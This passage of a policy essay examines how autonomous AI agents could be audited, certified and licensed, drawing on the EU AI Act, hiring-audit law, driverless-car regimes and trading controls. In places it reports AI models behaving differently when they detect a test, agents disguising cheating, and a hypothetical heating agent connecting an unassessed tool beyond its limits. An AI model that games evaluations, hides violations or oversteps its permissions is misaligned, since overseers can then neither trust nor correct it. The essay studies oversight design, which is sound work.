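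OpenAI's programme is more restricted. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo's work comes closest to an audit of unattended operation, because it covers models in use inside OpenAI, including records of flagged behaviour and interventions.

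Critics compared this with the promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that evaluators would have access like that of employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the programme is welcome, since nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but does not meet Altman's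 commitment. That is a fair reading, because the missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack were things staff had noticed and said to one another, which are hard to discover through approved interviews.

The small number of evaluators is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, in comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and that large banks have teams of resident examiners. The sampling formula partly addresses his objection, because its bound depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the log. Six people could read 30,000 randomly chosen agent decisions in about three weeks. But Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August alone, and at that volume a rate of 1 in 10,000 would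 mean over 100,000 violations a month. Evaluators with so little time may well learn more by investigating decisions that look strange than by establishing a violation rate.

### New York City's audit law in practice

The Illinois audits begin in 2028, so the best evidence on mandatory AI audits comes from an older hiring law, New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. Employers that use automated tools to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias no more than a year before they use it, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates. The auditor normally works from historical data on the tool's real use, so this is closer to an audit of the log than anything in the Illinois Act.

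The auditor divides the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no passing score, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has complied with it, although other discrimination laws still apply. Penalties are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and they can accumulate daily.

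Few employers appear to have published anything. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, or fewer than 5% of employers in each case. The low count does not prove that the other employers broke the law. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrides a human conclusion. Each employer decides whether its own tool meets this test, so outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing was required to publish. An employer can also avoid the audit by keeping a person nominally in charge, even one who nearly always follows the tool.

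The New York State Comptroller audited the city department responsible for enforcing the law in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025). The department relied on complaints but had received only two in two years. Rejected applicants rarely know that software rejected them, and when the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline about automated hiring tools, 75% were misdirected. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

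Illinois may avoid some of New York's difficulty. Its revenue threshold leaves few companies to check, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed a disclosure statement, so a missing audit should be easy to spot. A law covering every landlord who uses an AI agent to control heating would have the same difficulty as New York's, unless the landlords also had to register.

### Auditors chosen and paid by the company

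In all of these arrangements, the company chooses its auditor, and in most it also pays the auditor. An auditor who delivers bad news may lose the next contract, even if the fee for this one is fixed. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* gives the example of Accenture, a consultancy that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

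*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a field experiment on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally hired their own pollution auditors, whose reports clustered just below the legal limit even when true emissions were higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things together, it does not show what random assignment would achieve alone. Measuring pollution is also easier than judging whether an AI agent exceeded its instructions.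 None of the AI audit laws described above assigns auditors at random, but California's registry would provide a list to draw from.

The risk of losing registration gives an auditor a reason to be careful, and so does liability. Courts have been reluctant to make financial auditors pay everyone who relies on their work. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on accounts certified by negligent auditors. New York's highest court refused to hold the auditors liable to the lender for negligence, though it allowed for a claim of fraud. It feared that auditors would otherwise owe an indeterminate amount to an indeterminate class of people. The injured tenant would have a better argument than the lender, because she suffered a physical injury and belongs to a known group of residents. But an auditor who faces large claims may respond by filling its reports with exclusions, which would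 leave her with little protection.

### Audits without agreed criteria

Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against detailed accounting standards. For AI audits, Illinois lets the developer decide much of what it is audited against, the White House accord relies on the company's own intentions, and California relies on standards that may not exist. A company can therefore pass an audit by promising little. Requiring companies to publish the framework or the audit summary helps outsiders see how little a company promised, but does not make it promise more.

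The problem is less severe for a system with one narrow job. The manager's instructions already contain several criteria, such as a spending limit, and housing law may require a minimum temperature. An auditor could count every action that broke one of these rules, but would find it harder to judge afterwards whether the agent was right to accept a supplier's offer. The housing company could avoid that question by writing down beforehand that the agent may not deal with new suppliers, which would also make the audit cheaper.

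### Agents that behave differently when tested

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly during it. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road. An AI model may also behave differently under test, even if no engineer planned it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, which found that models behave differently when they know they are being evaluated. In one of those studies, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, and the rate of such actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often mentioned that it was being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness accounted for part of the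 improvement. Although o3 is now an old model, nothing suggests that newer ones are worse at recognising a test.

Reading the log is like measuring a car's exhaust on the road. The auditor can choose which nights to check after they have passed, so neither the agent nor the company can prepare for them. An agent might still suspect that someone reads every log, as the agents at OpenAI did when they disguised their cheating. If the suspicion makes the agent follow its instructions every night, it does the tenants no harm. If it leads the agent to hide its violations, the audit's reliability depends on how well the log is protected against tampering.

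Companies can prepare for an audit, for example by narrowing the agent's permissions in the week the auditor visits. Unannounced access prevents this, but the Illinois Act provides only for an annual audit and does not mention surprise visits. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that intermittent oversight does not give regulators suitable tools for agents. An auditor with standing access could instead read 82 random actions from each night's log, or about 30,000 a year, in about two hours a day. If a new tool pushed the violation rate up to 1%, this auditor would have a 56% chance of seeing a violation in the first night's sample and a 92% chance within three nights. An annual auditor might not learn of the change for months.

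## Certification of systems that change in use

Certification is a formal statement, before or during use, that a system or organisation meets set requirements. People rely on a certificate after it is issued, whereas an auditor reports what a system has already done. A housing company with no engineers of its own could buy a certified heating agent and trust that somebody competent had checked it. But the agent it runs in January may differ from the one checked in October. The AI Act takes its approach to certification from EU product safety law, which also covers toys, lifts and medical devices. Those products are much closer than agents to the static artifacts that Gardhouse and colleagues describe.

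### The EU procedure step by step

The AI Act's procedure for high-risk systems is called conformity assessment, and it works roughly as follows:

1. The provider defines the system's intended purpose and works out whether that purpose makes it high-risk.
2. The provider builds the system to meet the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also sets up a quality management system, meaning the procedures by which it controls design, testing and monitoring.
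3. The provider collects evidence of compliance. It may follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, the law presumes that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.
4. The provider checks the system itself, which the Act calls internal control, or a notified body does so. A notified body is a testing organisation, often private, that a national authority has approved for this work.
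5. The provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, keeps it for ten years, and attaches the CE marking familiar from household appliances.
6. The provider monitors the system after sale. If the system undergoes a substantial modification, it needs a new assessment.

Most stand-alone high-risk systems never go to a notified body. In seven of the eight high-risk fields listed in Annex III of the Act, including employment, education and critical infrastructure, providers assess their own systems under Article 43. In the eighth, biometrics, a provider may choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications issued by the Commission. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through the procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body.

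If the heating agent were classed as high-risk because it was part of critical infrastructure, the software firm would carry out the assessment on its own. The law would not require an outsider to test the agent, though a manager who saw the CE marking might reasonably assume that one had.

### The standards in December 2026

The first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, sets requirements for the provider's quality management system. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and according to Digital Policy Alert it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published its reference. Draft standards on risk management and cybersecurity went out for comment in May. The catalogue entry for the cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, gives a publication date of 12 January 2027.

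EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, so a software firm that follows it still has to show by other means that its agent keeps adequate logs or resists manipulation. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies expressly limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements that a standard covers. Nannini and colleagues add that the seven main standards depend on one another. Under EN 18286, the provider must identify every essential requirement that applies to its system and choose a way to meet it, but the other six standards contain most of the details of how to do so.

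The fast track lets the most delayed drafts skip a final vote, but CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the drafting committee will address comments from the public enquiry only in the next version. An expert who objects that a draft overlooks AI agents might therefore have to wait until the second edition for the committee to address the objection.

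Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, want the Commission to ensure that the technical committee writing the EU's AI standards explicitly addresses agents, including how accuracy requirements apply to open-ended tasks. Outsiders also find it hard to see how the committee makes its choices. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency matters because the committee's standards can determine in practice what the law requires of a provider.

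### What counts as one system

Before a provider can assess an agent, it has to know which components count as part of it. In May 2026 the European Commission opened a consultation on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats several AI systems as one if they have a combined purpose or if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. This extends to agents that coordinate linked actions, provided those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Freshfields, another law firm, notes a narrow exception for separable components that do purely procedural or preparatory work.

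The rule prevents a firm from avoiding regulation by, for example, splitting the screening of job applicants among four agents, none of which appears to decide anything. The draft also says that human involvement does not remove high-risk status, so a company could not escape the rules by adding a nominal reviewer, as employers can under New York City's hiring law.

The rule is less helpful in the heating case. If the software firm had sold a heating agent, a purchasing agent and a repairs agent as a package, it could have assessed them together. But the supplier's control tool came from another company and joined the system at 3:05 a.m. No provider had intended the combination, so it is hard to say what its intended purpose was or who should have assessed it.

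The draft also leaves some doubt about whether the agent is high-risk. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that most smart-home appliances are not high-risk if their failure would cause only discomfort or higher bills. But software that optimises combustion in a gas appliance is high-risk, even if the provider says its purpose is efficiency, because a failure could cause carbon monoxide poisoning or an explosion. A tenant's lawyer would compare a burst pipe to the gas appliance. The software firm would reply that the draft predates the July amendment, whose recitals exclude systems meant solely for efficiency. The rest of this section assumes that the agent is high-risk, since otherwise it needs no conformity assessment.

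### When a change requires a new assessment

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change, after the system has been placed on the market or put into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the essential requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

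The Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on EU product rules, has an older test for software. As Nannini and colleagues report it, a software change makes a product new in law if three conditions hold:

- The change alters the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the initial risk assessment did not anticipate.
- The nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased.
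- Someone makes the modified product available on the market or puts it into service.

The table applies both tests to three changes in the heating agent.

| Change | AI Act, Article 3(23) | Blue Guide |
|---|---|---|
| The agent switches to another plumber-booking tool from the provider's documented list | Not substantial, because the provider foresaw it | Fails the first condition |
| The agent finds in its own records that block C rarely complains, and starts cutting the heat there an hour earlier | Depends on whether the provider planned and tested such learning, and if not, on whether it affects compliance | The first two conditions may hold; the third is doubtful |
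| The agent connects a new supplier's control tool | Probably substantial, because it opens the heating system to an outsider whom nobody assessed | The first two conditions hold; the third is doubtful |

Whether the second change falls within the original assessment depends largely on the documentation. It would if the provider had written that the agent may shift the start of a temperature cut by up to an hour and had tested the effect on cold nights. Otherwise, a lawyer would have to ask whether an earlier cut makes the agent less robust or its risk assessment inaccurate, which might be the case in January but not in April.

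The third change should not count as foreseen just because the provider's documents say that the agent "may connect to compatible tools". A provider that has never seen the supplier's tool cannot have assessed its effect on the heating, and if such a sentence were enough, almost no change to an agent would be substantial. The provider could plausibly foresee a category of tools, such as read-only temperature sensors, because it can test what the worst member of that category would do.

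The Blue Guide's third condition is hard to apply because it was written with firmware updates and other discrete patches in mind. An update has a release date, but the heating agent kept running in the same building. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch between discrete events and continuous change the deepest structural tension in the current framework. That description may be too strong for the supplier's tool, which the agent connected at a definite minute, but it fits gradual learning much better.

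Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations. The housing company could therefore have to complete a full conformity assessment because of a change its software made without the manager's involvement, if the law treats that change as the company's own act.

### Whether a drifting agent can comply

Nannini and colleagues separate planned adaptation, such as choosing a listed tool, and continued learning after sale from a harder category they call emergent behavioural drift. Examples include an agent that finds new ways to combine its tools, builds up memories that gradually alter what it does, or learns to avoid oversight. Their argument about such agents has four steps:

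1. A provider may sell a high-risk system only if it can show that the system meets the essential requirements.
2. To show this, it must be able to tell whether the system still behaves within the limits it assessed.
3. If drift is untraceable, the provider cannot tell.
4. Therefore a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot lawfully be on the EU market.

The first premise is a fair statement of the Act, but the paper is wrong about when the Act's requirements apply. The paper, published in April 2026, says that the essential requirements are already binding and that its conclusion is "the current legal position, not a future regulatory risk". Most high-risk duties were not due to apply until August, and the July amendment has since postponed them, so the conclusion describes future law.

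According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the high-risk rules will cover operators of systems that were in service before the new dates only if the systems' designs change significantly afterwards. Drift in an agent's behaviour is the reason for reassessing it, but an agent that drifts while its design stays the same could arguably remain outside the rules for years.

One objection to the second premise is that the assessment may never have set clear limits. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that the Act's idea of accuracy assumes there is a correct answer, which a task such as allocating housing assistance does not have. A provider can say precisely when a flat is too cold, but not which of five suppliers the agent should have chosen. If the provider never defined good behaviour, it has no standard for measuring drift.

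The other objection is that a provider may not need to follow every change in an agent's behaviour if something outside the agent limits its effects. If a separate thermostat keeps every flat above 15 degrees, the software firm can guarantee that minimum without knowing how the agent's behaviour has changed. This does not fully refute the premise, because the agent could still drift towards keeping the same few tenants' flats the coldest every night, even with every flat above 15 degrees. But the thermostat does reduce how much the provider has to trace.

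The third premise is true by definition, so the practical question is how much drift is untraceable. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath that measured several kinds of drift in groups of AI agents and found that it followed irregular paths. They also say that no validated methods for showing conformity have been published yet. These claims are compatible because a researcher may be able to measure drift that a notified body has no accepted way to certify.

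Part of the difficulty is distinguishing drift from ordinary variation. Suppose the agent made an average of eight large temperature cuts a night when the provider tested it. If the cuts are independent, chance alone produces 17 or more about once in 270 nights, so the firm sets an alarm at 17. If the average then drifts up to 12, the alarm has only about a 10% chance of going off on any one night. Over two weeks, however, the firm would expect 112 cuts without drift and 168 with it, and an alarm set at 145 would detect the change about 96% of the time. Real cuts depend on the weather and are not independent, which makes drift harder to detect. A firm that counts the right thing can still detect this kind of drift, but it may take two weeks, which is too long for a tenant in a cold flat to wait.

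Comparing the agent's current tools with the documented list would have exposed the supplier's tool at once, but a count would have missed it because it arrived in a single action. Nannini and colleagues recommend both methods: regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, and continuous monitoring with thresholds that trigger a reassessment. Their conclusion therefore applies only to providers who cannot or do not track changes that matter to safety.

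### Certificates that allow for change

A certifier could approve the agent only for stated conditions and actions. The heating agent's certificate might cover only listed tools, outdoor temperatures above minus ten and indoor temperatures above 15, and exclude new suppliers. Regulators of driverless cars use similar limits. These limits are effective only if software outside the model enforces them. Nannini and colleagues observe that telling a model not to delete files is only a suggestion, whereas an agent with no delete function cannot delete them. The third change in the table could not have happened if the heating agent had lacked a function for connecting tools.

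The certificate could also cover planned changes. For medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration can already authorise a manufacturer's change plan along with the device, and the manufacturer may then make those changes without a new application. Article 43(4) gives EU providers a comparable option for systems that continue to learn.

Fixed limits make the agent less useful, because it cannot accept a good offer from a new supplier at night. The agent may still cause harm through a series of permitted actions, which Nannini and colleagues say current security measures do not prevent.

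A certificate can also expire. Under Article 44, certificates from notified bodies last up to four years for the systems in Annex III and up to five for those in regulated products, and can be renewed after a reassessment. Over four years, the heating agent would take 5.84 million actions, and its model would change 52 times if the provider updated it every four weeks. A provider that assesses its own agent receives no such certificate.

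A certificate could instead depend on monitoring data and lapse when a threshold is crossed or the data stop arriving. The Act already requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, so some of the data should exist. But if the certificate lapsed on a January night, the housing company could no longer lawfully use its agent to heat 2,000 flats. The certifier would therefore have to approve a fallback, such as ordinary thermostats with fixed settings. Someone other than the provider would also need to check the data, since the provider would lose sales if the data showed problems.

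A certifier could also approve the organisation, possibly against EN 18286, and leave it to manage the changes. Nannini and colleagues contrast EN 18286, which covers risks to people outside the organisation, with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management that covers risks to the organisation. EN 18286 therefore serves the tenant better. An organisation's certificate remains valid when the model changes, and a well-run firm is more likely to notice drift and withdraw a bad update. But a firm can follow all its procedures and still sell an agent that signs contracts with strangers.

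Of these options, enforced limits would have helped the injured tenant most, because they could have stopped the connection before it caused harm. Monitoring and organisational certification are better suited to checking that the limits still work and make sense.

### How certified implants came to contain industrial silicone

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a CE marking. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had assessed the company's quality system and the design of its implants. PIP then filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. French authorities discovered this in 2010, when hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

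In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the EU considered a claim by a German woman who had had her implants removed. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body, visited the factory of the manufacturer, PIP, eight times between 1998 and 2008, and announced every visit. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. The claimant argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using the approved silicone. The Court held that the law at the time imposed no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or read business records. A notified body had to take the necessary steps only when it had evidence that a device might not comply.

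The product described in the documents TÜV Rheinland had approved differed from the one PIP supplied. PIP caused the difference deliberately, but an agent can drift from its documentation without anyone intending it. In both cases, the certifier has to examine what the company actually supplies and compare it with records that someone else keeps. For the heating agent, that means the log from ordinary nights and the supplier's own records.

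In 2013 the European Commission tightened its rules on appointing and supervising notified bodies for medical devices, and recommended unannounced audits of manufacturers. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, a notified body must carry out such an audit at least once every five years and test a sample from the manufacturer's products or production process.

The AI Act has adopted these lessons only in part. The procedure in Annex VII, which involves a notified body, requires periodic audits of the provider's quality system and allows the body to run additional tests on the AI system, but it does not mention unannounced visits. The procedure does not apply to the heating agent or to most other stand-alone high-risk systems, whose providers assess their own compliance.

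### California's voluntary scheme

California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, regulates organisations that assess AI but does not require anyone to use them. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". An auditor must have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing methods to assess them. The agency must consider whether the auditor can do this for a system in operation, which is encouraging for the oversight of agents that change after release.

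A designated organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. It must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its funding that affect its independence. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing organisations that take into account factors such as conflicts of interest, misrepresentation in audit reports and poor cybersecurity. These rules do not guarantee that a particular AI system is safe, and SB 813 states that it is not a state endorsement of any system.

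CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's amendments, shows that an early version would have let approved private bodies certify AI models and applications and withdraw certification from those that no longer met their requirements. If a certified system injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. If the system had changed in use, this presumption could have protected the developer even though the certificate was out of date by the time of the accident. Legislators removed both the certification scheme and the presumption. Under the signed law, an audit performed to one of the scheme's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a claim for harm, and a developer is not liable merely because it failed to follow such a standard.

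## A licensed organisation in place of a human operator

A certified heating agent still needs someone to answer for it on an ordinary night. Much of the law looks for that someone at the controls, such as a driver or a trader. A legislature can instead choose an organisation before the system starts work and hold it responsible for what the system does, whether or not any of its staff were watching. This responsible-entity model has five elements:

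- A public authority must give permission before the system runs, usually for stated places and conditions.
- A public record names the organisation that answers for the system.
- That organisation has duties for as long as the system operates.
- It must report incidents to the authority.
- The authority can restrict or suspend the permission.

The AI Act includes parts of this model, including monitoring after sale, but most stand-alone high-risk systems do not need approval from an outside body. Driverless cars and automated trading show how the full model works.

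### The companies behind a British driverless car

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* comes close to defining unattended operation. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The government may authorise a car that can travel autonomously in a safe and legal way, and the authorisation must specify the locations and circumstances in which it can do so.

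Each authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to meet the standard. The company must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. An authorisation takes effect only when the government enters it in a public register that names the company. If there had been a similar register for heating agents, the tenant's lawyer could have found the responsible firm within minutes.

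Some authorised cars will still need a person who can take over. The Act calls this person the user-in-charge, someone in the car who is in a position to control it but is not doing so while the self-driving feature is engaged. With some exceptions, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. This prevents the kind of moral crumple zone that Elish describes, where the person in the seat is blamed for the software's driving.

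The car may issue a transition demand, the Act's term for a request that the user-in-charge take over. The immunity ends if the person does not take control within the time allowed. The government must set requirements designed to ensure that people can perceive the demand, that they have enough time to respond, and that the car deals safely with a failure to respond. A similar rule would suit an agent that wakes a manager for approval. If he slept through the call, the heating agent would have to hold a safe temperature until someone answered.

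The Act allows the government to license a no-user-in-charge operator for journeys without a user-in-charge. The operator is generally responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. If an authorised car breaks a traffic rule, the government can order the self-driving entity to change its practices, compensate other road users or pay a penalty. The entity avoids these sanctions only if the operator's breach of its own duties wholly caused the infraction. In the heating case, the software firm would resemble the self-driving entity and the housing company the operator. Under the same test, the housing company's failure to answer an alarm would not excuse the software firm if the firm's agent had connected a stranger's tool. A regulator could penalise both companies without identifying which engineer made a mistake.

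The Act still holds people responsible, but for the information they give the government rather than for how the car drives. Its heaviest penalties are for giving false safety information or withholding information the government requires. These offences can lead to five years in prison, or up to 14 if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that accurate information would have warned about. The government can also require a company to nominate an individual who is responsible for its information. If the company commits one of these offences, that individual is also guilty unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions.

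### Britain's unfinished scheme

Most of this scheme was not yet operating in December 2026. The UK government cannot authorise any car until a statement of safety principles takes effect. In June it published *Automated vehicles* (2026), which opened a consultation on a draft. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the draft contains ten principles, and the government expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

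Since 15 May 2026, a separate permit scheme for passenger services has allowed trials without a driver. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that no operator in London had completed even the scheme's first stage by early September. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers that month under ordinary private hire licences, which require a licensed driver who stays legally responsible throughout the journey.

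The division of power between national and local government is also contested. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) explains that the government grants the permits but needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The committee wants Transport for London to grant the permits instead. It also doubts that safety results from American cities will apply to London's complex roads, which is a fair objection to granting permission based on tests done elsewhere.

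### California's permits and traffic notices

California has much more experience because driverless taxis already carry passengers there. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to manufacturers and adopted stricter rules on 28 April 2026, which it describes in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy its vehicles commercially. It must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and present a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

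The mileage alone is weak evidence of safety. By the auditor's formula, 50,000 miles without a crash puts the upper bound on the crash rate at about one per 16,700 miles. American drivers have a police-recorded crash roughly once every half a million miles, so a car could pass the test with a crash rate 30 times higher. The duties that continue after the permit is issued therefore matter more than the mileage.

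Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule. According to the DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer can leave the notice in the car with its registration papers or hand it to a company representative. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the incident as dangerous. The memo mentions no fine, but a company that fails to forward a notice can lose its permit. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* adds that repeated or severe violations can lead to "incremental enforcement actions", up to revocation.

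The April rules also require companies to respond to calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. These duties give outsiders a way to reach someone who can act, which was missing in the heating case. If the housing company had been required to meet the same 30-second limit as a condition of running its agent at night, a tenant's call to the fire brigade might have brought the heating back before the pipe burst.

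### What the regulator learned about Cruise

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped, failed to detect her underneath, and then dragged her as it tried to pull over (KTVU, *Cruise fined $500,000 for filing false report about driverless car dragging pedestrian*, 2024).

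Cruise met the California DMV the next day. Cruise's outside lawyers later reported that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor connection but had not pointed out the dragging. On 24 October, the DMV suspended the company's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Its suspension order found that Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover manoeuvre, which had increased the risk of further injury.

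Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to the federal road safety regulator, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. It agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve the criminal charge. This was a small sum for a General Motors subsidiary, and losing the permits did far more damage. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

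The DMV could act quickly because it already knew which company was responsible and did not have to prove that any employee had driven carelessly. But the company kept its permits for three weeks after an accident on a public street, partly because the regulator had an incomplete account of it. How well a licence works depends on what the regulator knows about the licensed company's conduct, so an incident report should include the raw recording as well as the company's summary.

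Under the April 2026 rules, the DMV can also impose restrictions narrower than a suspension, such as limits on fleet size, location, speed or weather. It used a restriction of this kind against Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that on 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, after three of them entered a closed construction zone and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions.

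The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo could still carry passengers on ordinary streets and test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. Encouragingly, the DMV acted on near misses before anybody was hurt. But Waymo had already paused freeway rides, recalled nearly 3,900 cars and taken corrective action after similar incidents in the spring. A responsible company may promise a repair that does not work, so the regulator has to keep checking after it accepts one.

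### Limits and kill functions in automated trading

Financial regulators have long dealt with software that acts faster than people. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer determines details of orders "with limited or no human intervention". Article 17 requires investment firms that trade this way to have resilient systems, suitable trading limits, and controls that prevent erroneous orders. They must tell the authorities that they use algorithms, and the authorities can demand details of their strategies and limits. Firms that trade at high frequency must also keep accurate, time-sequenced records of every order, including cancelled ones.

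Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a technical standard in force since 2018, turns these duties into engineering requirements. Firms must test algorithms separately from the live market, and a person designated by senior management must authorise each deployment or substantial update. The table lists several other safeguards, each with a possible counterpart for the heating agent.

| Safeguard | What it does in trading | Possible counterpart in heating |
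|---|---|---|
| Limited first deployment | Caps the instruments, orders, positions and markets a new algorithm may use | The agent runs one block before it runs 2,000 flats |
| Limits before each order | Blocks orders outside set prices, values or volumes | The control system rejects any target below 15 degrees |
| Limit on repetition | Disables a strategy after a set number of executions until a designated employee restarts it | The agent stops after ten large temperature cuts in one night |
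| Live monitoring | Sends staff an alert within five seconds of a relevant event | A fall in pipe pressure triggers an alarm at a staffed desk |
| Kill function | Cancels some or all unexecuted orders at once | One command withdraws pending offers and restores standard settings |

These rules still require a trader in charge of the algorithm and a separate risk function to monitor it in real time while it is sending orders. For AI agents, this arrangement is called a human on the loop. It is backed by automatic limits that work even if the human does nothing.

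In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) 2010 market access rule places similar duties on the broker through which orders reach an exchange. The broker must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear erroneous. With narrow exceptions, it must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", even if a customer wrote the algorithm. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. Investigators therefore start with the firm that controlled access to the market, whoever designed the trading strategy.

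### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The market access rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's order of October 2013 explains how. Knight used software that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. To prepare for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight replaced a disused function called Power Peg with new code activated by the same switch.

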